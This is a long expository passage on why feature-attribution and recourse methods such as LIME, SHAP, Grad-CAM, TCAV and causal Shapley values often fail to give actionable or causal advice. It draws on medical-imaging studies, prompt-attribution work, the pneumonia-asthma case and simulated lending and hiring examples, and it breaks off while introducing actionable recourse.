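A lender can find out why the scores shift. If it repeats the calculation with the same model, person and settings, any difference is noise, which larger samples will reduce. If two similar applicants still get different advice with larger samples, the lender can run the model on both suggested changes for both applicants. In the x² example, lowering x by 2 works for a person at −1 but not for a person at 1, so their advice has to differ. Near the centre of the circle, each person's advice also works for the other, so the lender could offer both options to both people.

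Sometimes a suggested change fails even for the person who received it. Such advice is wrong even if LIME or SHAP produces it on every run.

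## Features too small or too technical to act on

LIME and SHAP score whatever a model takes as input. In a loan model, that may be income, which a person can consider raising. In other models, it is a pixel, part of a word, or a column that a developer made to turn a category into numbers. Scores for such inputs can be exact and the same on every run, yet not correspond to anything a person could do. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the respondents, 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution, more than any other type of method, and 44.1 per cent had trouble explaining their results to end users.

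### Pixels

Explanation methods for images usually display their scores as a heat map, which colours the pixels that contributed most to the prediction. A bright patch on a chest X-ray shows which area affected the prediction, but not whether the cause was, for example, the density of the tissue, the shape of an edge or a tube in the patient's chest. A doctor would react differently to each. Orgad and colleagues write that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and they consider translating a model's internal signals into such terms a critical bottleneck.

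In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested heat maps on chest X-rays. They trained two neural networks on X-rays from one US hospital to detect findings such as an enlarged heart, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Their heat maps came mainly from Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that raised a network's score for a finding. On 520 findings that radiologists had outlined, the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5 per cent of the time for one network and 38.1 per cent for the other. Other radiologists, asked for the most representative point, marked one inside the outline 88.8 per cent of the time. The better network's maps located 96 per cent of enlarged hearts at the US hospital but only 5 per cent of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi.

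Between 47 and 66 per cent of the networks' findings were false alarms, so a doctor would mainly want to know which ones to dismiss. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image, so a value of 1 means an even spread. For the better network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both real findings and false alarms. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of that network's findings with the most concentrated maps cut the share of false alarms from 56.6 to 50.3 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest model confidence cut it to 42.1 per cent. At the US hospital, choosing by the maps was slightly worse than keeping everything. LIME and SHAP, tested on smaller samples, did little better. Their reported scores for separating real findings from false alarms ranged from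 0.41 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For the better network, there is an exact reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the map satisfies

sum of the map over all locations = number of locations × (score for the finding − a constant)

The map therefore divides the network's score among the parts of the image. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as it does for a real finding. But concentration on the chest is a coarse measure, and Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

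Doctors can also fail to find any meaning in the highlighted regions. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* describes doctors who studied heat maps for a model that infers a patient's sex from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They could not identify any clinically meaningful part of the waveform that consistently influenced the model. This was a hard case, because doctors themselves don't know how to infer sex from these recordings.

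### Words in a prompt

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. TokenSHAP, a version of SHAP for prompts, scores each token by removing different combinations of tokens, running the model on the rest and measuring how similar each answer is to the original answer. But people write and edit prompts in phrases. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding prompt whose scores are scattered over many tokens, so a developer can't easily tell whether a requirement about upper and lower case affected the model's answer.

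*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, a method that scores only words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. Most versions of ConceptX also replace each word they test instead of deleting it, which keeps the sentence grammatical. One experiment used 240 prompts that invited stereotyped answers by adding "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of the cases, compared with under 10 per cent for TokenSHAP. Having fewer words to rank made the task easier for ConceptX, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

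They also tested whether the scores could guide an edit. They removed the highest-scoring word from sentences in film reviews and measured how much the probability of the original sentiment changed.

| How the word was chosen | Change, explaining Gemma-3-4B | Change, explaining Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| ConceptX, best version | 0.30 | 0.25 |
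| Asking GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both kinds of score clearly beat random choice. TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX on Gemma, probably because Gemma relies on words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX ignores. The best method was to ask another language model, GPT-4o mini, which word was most responsible, without using any attribution scores. However, a separate classifier judged the edited sentences, so a method could do well by picking an emotional word even if the model being explained had not relied on it.

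Another difficulty is that a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that storing and reusing the model's answers keeps the scores consistent with Shapley's rules, but may make the model seem less random to users than it is. The paper leaves the effect on users to future work.

### Coded columns, ratios and averages

Even named columns in a table can be hard to understand. Many models can't take a word such as "renting" as input, so developers often give each possible answer its own yes-or-no column. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes showing feature scores to social workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The model had more than 400 features, including "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Most of the users' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than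 the model or the type of explanation. One expert saw that two missing parental birth dates had lowered a family's risk score and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

Ratios raise a different problem, because several actions can change one feature and one action can change several features. Suppose a lender gives 1 point for every 100 dollars of monthly income and takes off 2 points for every percentage point of debt ratio. An applicant earns 4,000 dollars a month and pays 1,000 of it on debts, a ratio of 25 per cent. Cutting the payments to 800 brings the ratio to 20 per cent and adds 10 points. A raise to 5,000 also brings the ratio to 20 per cent, but it adds another 10 points through income, for a total of 20. In a linear model, the value of an action is

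effect of the action = Σ w_j × (change in x_j that the action causes)

where w_j is the slope of feature j. If this applicant is average on both features, however, both SHAP scores are zero.

Averages can be even further from anything a person does. Someone with two accounts, aged ten and two years, has an average account age of six years. Opening a third account lowers the average to four, increases the number of accounts and usually increases the total credit available. The LIME or SHAP score for average account age covers only the first of these effects.

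### Adding up the scores of a group

The simplest remedy is to group related features and add up their scores. When several columns code one answer, the data determine the group. Otherwise someone has to choose which features to group, and that choice can hide a feature the person could change. In the 600-point loan example, credit history, missed payments and card use scored −50, −30 and −10. Combined as "credit record", they score −90, which correctly accounts for the applicant's whole gap from the average. But the applicant can no longer see the score for card use, the one item in the group that they could quickly improve.

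For SHAP, adding up can also give the wrong total. Suppose a lender approves only people who own their home and have a steady job. Housing has three possible answers (owning, renting and living with family), which the developers code in two columns, "owns" and "rents". The model checks both columns and refuses anyone who has a 0 for "owns" or a 1 for "rents". Now compare a renter without a job with a single background case, an owner with a job. Whichever of the three columns SHAP reveals first, the output falls from 1 to 0 and the other two change nothing, so each column scores −1/3. Housing then adds up to −2/3 and the job gets −1/3. If SHAP instead reveals both housing columns together, as one feature, housing and the job score −1/2 each. Adding up made housing look twice as important as the job only because it takes up two columns. (It also required running the model on someone who both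 owns and rents.)

Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) proved in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* that revealing the columns together gives the score that the uncoded feature would have had. Adding up the columns' separate scores generally does not, and in one of their examples it gave the wrong sign. The two approaches ranked the features differently for 10 per cent of 5,000 people in census data with four categorical features. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) contains the same result. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up "a common misconception" and recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The two approaches agree for a linear model with independently filled gaps, where the order in which columns are revealed doesn't matter.

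Text can also be scored by token or by sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores into sentence scores, but notes that methods that alter the input can alter whole sentences instead. Averaging can hide a decisive word. If one token in a ten-token sentence scores 1 and the rest score 0, the sentence scores only 0.1.

### Image patches and prompt segments

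LIME doesn't need to add up pixel scores on images because it hides whole patches, called superpixels, from the start. An algorithm normally draws these patches. Chapagai and colleagues used quickshift, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour, so the borders need not follow anatomy. The choice of patches matters, as LIME's scores for the rejected profile picture showed when people drew the patches by hand.

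Zytek and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants classified images using only the most important superpixels, selected by either other people or SHAP. The human selections were not necessarily more helpful. A superpixel also shows only a location in the image, so a radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of lung instead of highlighted pixels still has to guess what in that patch affected the model's prediction.

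A person can at least understand a segment of a prompt. Vitale and colleagues' method, FeatureSHAP, splits the input into segments, removes combinations of them and compares the resulting outputs. A language model chooses the segments in written instructions, while a parser splits program code between statements. A prompt of 200 tokens might become eight segments, which reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

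To test the scores, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into prompts, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. The sentence scored 0.01 to 0.05 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for randomly assigned scores. This test was fairly easy because the score is partly based on comparing the outputs for the full prompt with and without the sentence, and they had kept only cases where those outputs matched. When they inserted a more plausible sentence from another prompt, GPT-5-mini did about as well by estimating the scores from the prompt and output.

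They also showed six explanations to 37 people, about 70 per cent of them master's or doctoral students. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. Participants did not rate token-level scores for comparison, so the survey cannot show that segments are better. One participant worried that they "might mistakenly accept generated code" that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others. Another said the scores would lead them to write a better prompt.

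The scores often don't show how to improve the prompt. Vitale and colleagues explain that a requirement may score near zero because the model ignored it or because the model would have met it anyway. A developer should emphasise the requirement in the first case but could delete it in the second. They also acknowledge that a model may rely on cues that don't match the prompt segments.

### Terms that users already know

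Zytek and colleagues recommend translating features from the form a model needs back into the form its users know. Some translations simply reverse the developers' data preparation. If incomes average 52,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 30,000, a model may receive an income of 40,000 as −0.4, and the explanation should show 40,000. Similarly, "Gender is female: TRUE" becomes "gender: female". Explanations should also mark values that the developers filled in where data was missing.

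Other translations need experts in the field to decide how to group values or features. Child-welfare workers thought in terms of infants, toddlers and teenagers, so those age groups suited them better than ranges of equal width. Designers of online courses could combine hours of video watched and homework attempts into "participation". Someone then has to recalculate the scores, because recoding a feature can change them.

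Raw data is sometimes easier to use than summaries of it. Security analysts looking for infected computers got little from summary features such as the number of failed requests for web addresses. They had to investigate the specific addresses a computer requested, so the original logs were more useful. Similarly, six clinicians trying to predict complications after heart surgery found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals.

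These lessons come mainly from working with users in five fields, without controlled comparisons of translated and untranslated features. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that had directly measured interpretability with users. The researchers deliberately did not address whether a feature is actionable or causal. For example, a social worker can easily understand "the child has no siblings", but neither the worker nor the family can do anything about it.

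Explanations of image models can be translated in a similar way. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* combines heat maps of brain scans with the measured thickness and volume of each region, and produces written reports on the abnormal regions. A clinician can then read about a thin region instead of a bright patch. But the added measurements do not show that the network relied on thickness, and according to the paper, the framework does not capture the network's entire decision process.

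### Concepts

Concept-based methods try to show what a model detected in an image, not only which regions it used. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them, including TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018.

A TCAV user first collects example images of a concept, such as polyps, and others without it. The program runs both sets through the network, records the activity in one of its layers and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary then stands for "more polyp". For every image in a class, the program calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for the class:

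TCAV score = images whose class output would rise / all images in the class

Storås and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. The polyp concept scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, while the medical instruments concept had no significant effect. The result is reassuring but not surprising, since every abnormal image in the test set contained a polyp. TCAV also tests only the concepts that the user thinks of.

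Concept Relevance Propagation draws a separate heat map for each concept that the network has learned. Of five experienced gastroenterologists who judged the results, three liked the TCAV scores but only two liked the concept heat maps, which several found too complex to use during a procedure. When asked which type of explanation they preferred, each gave a different answer, and one preferred none. Storås and colleagues concluded that the methods were not ready for clinics but could help developers. For instance, a related method showed that the network used a green inset marking the scope's position when it classified images as normal.

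Concept-based explanations are popular, but the evidence for them is thin. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concepts were the most common topic, at 31 per cent, but only 11 per cent of all the papers included a study with users.

People need more than the name of a concept to know what to change. TCAV gives a direction, but that direction is inside the network, and the score describes a whole class of images. A score of 1 means that moving in that direction would raise the output for every image in the class. It doesn't show how much the output would rise, how large a change would alter the prediction for one patient, or whether anyone could make that change. A concept can even be harder to act on than the features behind it. If a lender told the applicant with 580 points that "financial stability"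 had counted against them, the applicant would know less about what to do than if the lender had named card use.

Concepts become easier to act on when users have a control for each one. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) presents a system that lets people adjust a text's attributes with on-screen controls. The system highlights the words that a control affects, which it finds by setting that control to zero, leaving the others unchanged and comparing the results. The highlighted words matched the observed direction of change 81.4 per cent of the time, against 67.2 per cent for neutral words. The paper calls the highlights indicators, not causal explanations, but users can check them by moving the control.

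### When fine detail helps

According to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, researchers first made heat maps for developers who were looking for faults. The fine shading suited that work because a fault can be as small as one token. But dermatologists who advised on the project said that the colours hid the lesion, so they had to keep switching back to the original image.

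*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used token scores to debug language models. The researchers found the first wrong token in a failed answer and a replacement that would have led to a correct answer. They then divided the difference in the model's preference for the two tokens among the input tokens. In one case, a small model put a comma in a travel itinerary that the user had asked for without commas. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma but didn't, whereas in a larger model it clearly did. A single score for the whole prompt would not have shown this.

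Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to turn a model away from its error. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the scores to find which part of a prompt to rewrite. But only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, had a clear wrong token and a replacement that met the study's criteria. Many of the mathematical errors that qualified remained unexplained. For failures that build up over several steps, Tan and colleagues propose scoring phrases or whole steps instead of tokens.

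Users who are not developers sometimes need scores for single tokens too. For example, they may want to trace a number, year or name in an answer back to the text the model was given, and scores for whole sentences are too coarse for that. The token-level method in *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was 11 to 23 per cent more accurate than earlier methods.

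## When changing an input does not change the real outcome

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid and turns away anyone whose predicted risk is high. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, which might get them in but would not make them less infectious. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses this example to distinguish getting a better prediction from improving the outcome the model predicts.

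LIME and SHAP describe what a model used to make its prediction. Changing an input and running the model again shows how the output responds. Neither shows what will happen when a person acts in the real world, because that depends on what causes the outcome, and a model can predict well without getting the causes right.

### Two features that rise and fall together

In the earlier retraining example, a lender's applicants had incomes and savings that moved together. Suppose half of them were high on both and half were low on both, and the lender got the model that uses only income. It outputs 1 (approve) for a high income and 0 for a low one. But people actually repay because they have savings to carry them through a bad month. An applicant who is low on both gets 0, and the average output is 1/2, so SHAP divides −1/2 between the two features.

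The result depends on how SHAP fills in a feature that hasn't been revealed. It can draw the value from all the background data, as if the features were independent. Revealing low savings first then leaves the expected output at 1/2, because half of the incomes it draws are high. Savings score 0 and income scores −1/2. Alternatively, SHAP can draw the value only from people who share the values already revealed. Low savings then imply a low income, so whichever feature is revealed first takes the expected output from 1/2 to 0. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores −1/4.

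| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP score, gaps filled independently | −1/2 | 0 |
| SHAP score, gaps filled from similar people | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Effect of an increase on the model's output | from 0 to 1 | none |
| Effect of an increase on repayment | none, if the person spends the extra | repayment more likely |

With the savings-only model, the independent scores would swap, but the scores based on similar people would stay at −1/4 each, so the applicant couldn't tell from them which model the lender had. An imperfect correlation can also split the score between the two inputs. If income and savings matched for only 90 per cent of people, the income model's scores would be −0.3 for income and −0.2 for savings.

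### What each way of filling gaps gets wrong

Researchers call the version based on similar people conditional SHAP and the independent version interventional or marginal SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores conditionally and treated independence as a shortcut. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional version should be the definition. They show that conditional SHAP gives credit to a feature the model ignores, using an abstract version of the income example. They also warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

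Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs of a program as the causes of its output. Setting one input to a new value leaves the other inputs as they were, so the others should keep their usual distribution. They stress that this applies only to causes inside the computer. "Interventional" in the method's name therefore refers to changing the income entered into the model, not the person's actual income.

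They also compared the two versions on linear models and found smaller errors with independent filling. But they measured error against the slope times the distance from the average, which is by definition what independent filling gives for a linear model. The comparison shows how much conditional scores can differ from that formula, but it can't show that the formula is the right standard.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice as a catch-22. Independent filling runs the model on cases that cannot exist. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, a filled-in row will almost always contain a product that doesn't match its factors. The model never saw such rows in training, so its outputs for them mean little, but those outputs still affect the scores. Slack and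 colleagues, whom the paper cites, exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial rows, so KernelSHAP's scores made the models look fair.

Conditional filling avoids impossible rows, but it requires estimating how every subset of the features relates to the rest. The scores also change when the data contain a redundant feature. When the lender approved only applicants with both a steady job and a deposit, an applicant with neither got −1/8 for each. If the data also include a second column that always matches the deposit column, conditional SHAP gives all three columns −1/12. The job's score shrinks in size by a third and the deposit's combined score grows by a third, although the lender makes the same decisions.

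*Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* proposes using medical knowledge to group features, as a step towards avoiding this trade-off in clinics. Neither version of SHAP can show what would make the applicant more likely to repay, because the formula does not include actual repayment.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that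 they died less often than other patients. An AAAS talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster.

A SHAP score showing that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk would describe such a model correctly, since changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in the record would raise the prediction. But a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of the prediction would take away the treatment that had kept their risk low.

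The researchers decided not to use their neural networks on patients, even though these were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression (0.5 is chance). The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks might have learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

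About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from the project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. It learned the same thing about asthma and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. Skipping a blood urea nitrogen test, which can reveal kidney damage, would not have protected anyone, but patients without a recorded result also had a lower predicted risk, apparently because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked healthy.

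Whether such a model needs correcting depends on its use. In the slides for the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, and the model predicts that well.

### A warning from SHAP's own documentation

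The project's researchers questioned the asthma rule because it was so surprising. A misleading pattern that sounds plausible is harder to catch. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives an example of each. Scott Lundberg, who co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP, also co-wrote this article.

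Researchers simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so that they would know the true effect of every feature, and trained an XGBoost model to predict who would renew. SHAP ranked discounts, advertising spending and reported bugs as the three most important features overall, but a manager who used the scores to decide what to change would have been wrong about all three.

Customers who reported more bugs had higher predicted renewals, even though reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into one made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they found and reported more bugs, and they also renewed more often. Bigger discounts went with lower predicted renewals because salespeople gave them to customers they expected to lose, although a discount made a customer slightly more likely to stay. Advertising seemed to increase renewals but had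 no effect on them. The company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product a lot or had a recent upgrade, and the model used that spending as a proxy for those two real causes. That result would have surprised nobody, so the company might have discovered the mistake only after increasing its advertising budget.

Sales calls had the opposite problem. They increased renewals, but SHAP understated their effect because each call also increased the customer's total number of interactions with the company, which was a separate feature. In the simulation code, a call adds three times as much to the chance-of-renewal formula through the extra interaction as it does directly. It adds still more by making the customer feel a greater need for the product. Changing only the sales-call column and rerunning the model would miss these indirect effects.

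The model did get the effect of the economy right, because that feature was unrelated to any of the others, recorded or not. Where features are related, Dillon and colleagues suggest methods designed to estimate causes. One of these, double machine learning, works as follows for advertising:

1. Predict advertising spending from the other features that might affect both spending and renewals.
2. Predict renewals from those same features.
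3. Check whether customers who received more advertising than predicted also renewed more than predicted.

This method correctly found no evidence that advertising worked (a p-value of 0.85). It failed for discounts, where it still estimated a large negative effect, because the data didn't record how much each customer needed the product. It can also hide a real effect if the analyst adjusts for something the action changes, for example by adjusting for interactions when estimating the effect of sales calls. The analyst therefore has to know something about the causes before starting.

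### Causal Shapley values

Some researchers have instead tried to build causal knowledge into the scores. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but change what goes into it:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This is the model's average output after someone sets the features in S to their values in the case being explained. The word "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. The features outside S take the values they would have after that intervention. For example, if the season affects the temperature, setting the season to winter lowers the temperatures used in the average, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

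A simplified version of Heskes and colleagues' bicycle rental example shows how the scores work. Suppose the yearly average temperature is 15 degrees, and a model ignores the season and predicts 100 more rentals for every extra degree. If one day in October and one in December are both 13 degrees, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for each. A normal October day is 17 degrees and a normal December day is 5.

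| | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, gaps filled independently | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal Shapley values | +100 | −300 | −500 | +300 |

For the December day, setting the season first lowers the expected temperature to 5 degrees and the expected prediction to 1,000 below average. Setting the temperature to the actual 13 degrees then adds 800. When the temperature comes first, it accounts for the whole −200 and the season adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −500 for the season and +300 for the temperature. The ordinary scores are the same for both days, but the causal scores differ because 13 degrees is cold for October and warm for December.

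The same thing happened with a model trained on real rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Ordinary SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, while causal Shapley values also attributed part of them to the season and differed between the two days.

To calculate these scores, the user has to supply a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Heskes and colleagues use a rough version, such as an arrow from all the date features to all the weather features. But the user must also decide why features within a group are related. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea might share a genetic cause, or each might make the other worse. If a model uses only sleep apnoea, obesity gets no credit in the first case and some in the second. Both explanations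 can fit the same data equally well, so the user needs other evidence to tell which is true.

Causal Shapley values, like ordinary ones, explain the model's prediction. Their causal graph connects the features to one another but leaves out the real outcome. The pneumonia data had no feature for intensive care, so these scores would probably still show asthma as lowering the risk. They also compare a case with the average, so they don't show how much anyone needs to change a feature.

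### Gaming a model and improving the outcome

König and colleagues (2022) include the real outcome in the causal graph. They call an action improvement if it makes the outcome better, and gaming if it only makes the prediction better. Suppose an employer uses a model to predict programming skill. A degree is one of the causes of skill, while activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is one of its effects. Both help the model predict skill, but only a degree makes someone a better programmer, so adding trivial updates on GitHub every day is gaming.

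They compared three kinds of recommendation on simulated people. A counterfactual explanation recommends the cheapest changes to the record that the model would accept. Causal recourse recommends the cheapest action that would lead to acceptance once its effects on other features are included. Their own method, improvement-focused causal recourse, recommends the cheapest action that is likely to make the person actually qualified. (Programs that search for such recommendations have difficulties of their own.)

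In the three datasets where gaming was possible, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse almost never improved the real outcome. In the programming example, both methods recommended that every applicant work on their GitHub profile. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience, which took more effort but made applicants suitable for the job. Causal recourse accounted for downstream effects but still failed because it optimized only for acceptance.

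An applicant who improves also needs the model to notice. If the model still predicts accurately after people have acted, then

chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

where γ is the probability that the action makes the person qualified and t is the probability at which the model accepts someone. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 0.9. With γ = 0.75 it could be as low as 0.5.

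All these results assume correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues (2022) acknowledge is rarely available. They also think gaming a model may be justified when the model does something morally questionable.

### When everyone follows the same advice

Lenders and employers regularly retrain their models on data that may include people who acted on earlier advice. If many applicants inflate their GitHub activity, it stops being a sign of skill, and the retrained model may stop using it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines when recommendations remain valid after such retraining.

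A simulation of college admissions used a causal model fitted to real students' data. It assumed that changing an effect of ability was easier than changing a cause, and counterfactual explanations and causal recourse both recommended the easier option. After the admissions model was retrained on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80 per cent. It did not fall for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The size of the drop partly reflects how easy each change was assumed to be, but the other simulated settings also showed severe drops.

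Changing a real cause usually protects an applicant from this, but not always. In another example from the 2025 paper, half of the applicants have a degree. An unrecorded trait, autonomy, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but only the qualified applicants without one are. The employer accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it accepts degree holders, 55 per cent of whom are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

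All the rejected applicants have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all get degrees, the roughly 18 per cent with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Suppose the previously rejected applicants, now with degrees, make up 20 of every 100 cases in the new training data. About 4 of those 20 are qualified. The other 80 cases include 40 ordinary degree holders, of whom 22 are qualified. In total, about 26 of the 60 degree holders are qualified, or 43 per cent. The retrained model therefore rejects everyone with a degree, including the people whom the degree made qualified.

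König and colleagues (2025) prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions, for example if the unrecorded influences are redrawn before the person reapplies. They advise recommending only actions that can improve a person's qualifications. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) offers model owners algorithms designed to settle on recommendations that remain stable as people act and the model is retrained.

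### Testing advice on real people

The subscription example and both sets of recourse experiments used simulated people, because researchers can never observe what would have happened if the same person had acted differently. These simulations show how advice based on a predictive model can fail, but not how often it fails in medicine, education or business. To find that out, researchers would need to run field studies in which they choose actions by their SHAP rankings and then measure what happens to people.

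A convincing study would need to compare the top-ranked action with alternatives, such as an action chosen by experienced staff. If a school offered tutoring because attendance had the highest SHAP score, and results then improved, the extra attention might have caused the improvement. Randomly assigning students to each option would show whether following the ranking helped more than giving students some other kind of extra help.

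Dillon and colleagues call randomised experiments the gold standard when important causes are missing from the data. The subscription company, for example, could offer discounts to randomly chosen customers. Customers with and without discounts would then need the product about equally, and a large enough experiment would show the small benefit of discounts. In medicine, Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Sometimes a fixed cutoff can replace an experiment. Applicants just above and just below a lender's threshold are probably similar, so comparing their later finances can show how getting the loan affected them.

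### When the model's response is enough

Someone appealing a decision may not need to know about real-world causes. König and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who is refused entry to an event because a model links their country of origin to a high Covid risk. Changing their country would be neither possible nor useful. But if the model would have let them in with a different country on the form, they have strong grounds for a complaint. An explanation limited to real causes of infection would leave out the country's effect on the decision.

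The choice between the two versions of SHAP also matters when an applicant appeals a decision. Suppose a lender's model receives each applicant's race but ignores it, and relies on postcodes that closely track race. Independent filling gives race a score of zero, which would seem to clear the lender. Conditional filling can give race a nonzero score, which might alert the applicant that postcode is standing in for it. But it could also do so when the model relies on something that has a legitimate link to repayment and happens to be correlated with race. The applicant would do better to ask the lender to rerun the application with only the postcode changed.

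If the lender promises to honour its advice, the model's response determines whether an applicant gets the loan. But an applicant who is approved without becoming any more able to repay could end up with a debt they cannot afford.

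## Methods that name a change, and where they fail

When a lender promises to honour its advice, an applicant needs to know a change that would lead the model to approve the application. Programs can find such a change, which LIME and SHAP scores leave out, by running the model on altered versions of the applicant's record. However, someone still has to decide which changes count as small, possible and worth making.

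### Finding the nearest approved case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit past cases. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the case instead. For a person x and a wanted output y′, it looks for the altered case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

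λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs far from the wanted one, y′, and d measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The program repeats the search with a larger λ each time until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution.

Years, percentages and dollars have no common unit, so the distance needs a scale for each feature. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the middle value:

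d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The applicant with 580 points needs 600. If the MADs are 5 years of credit history, 1 missed payment, 10 percentage points of card use and 20,000 dollars of income, then four more years of history are a distance of 0.8. Cutting card use by 10 percentage points or earning 20,000 dollars more is a distance of 1, and having two fewer missed payments is a distance of 2. The nearest approved case is therefore the same applicant four years later, which is useless to someone who needs the loan this year.

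### Adding limits, costs and choices

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search only among changes that are open to the person. If a is a change and A(x) is the set of changes available to person x, the problem becomes:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a in A(x)

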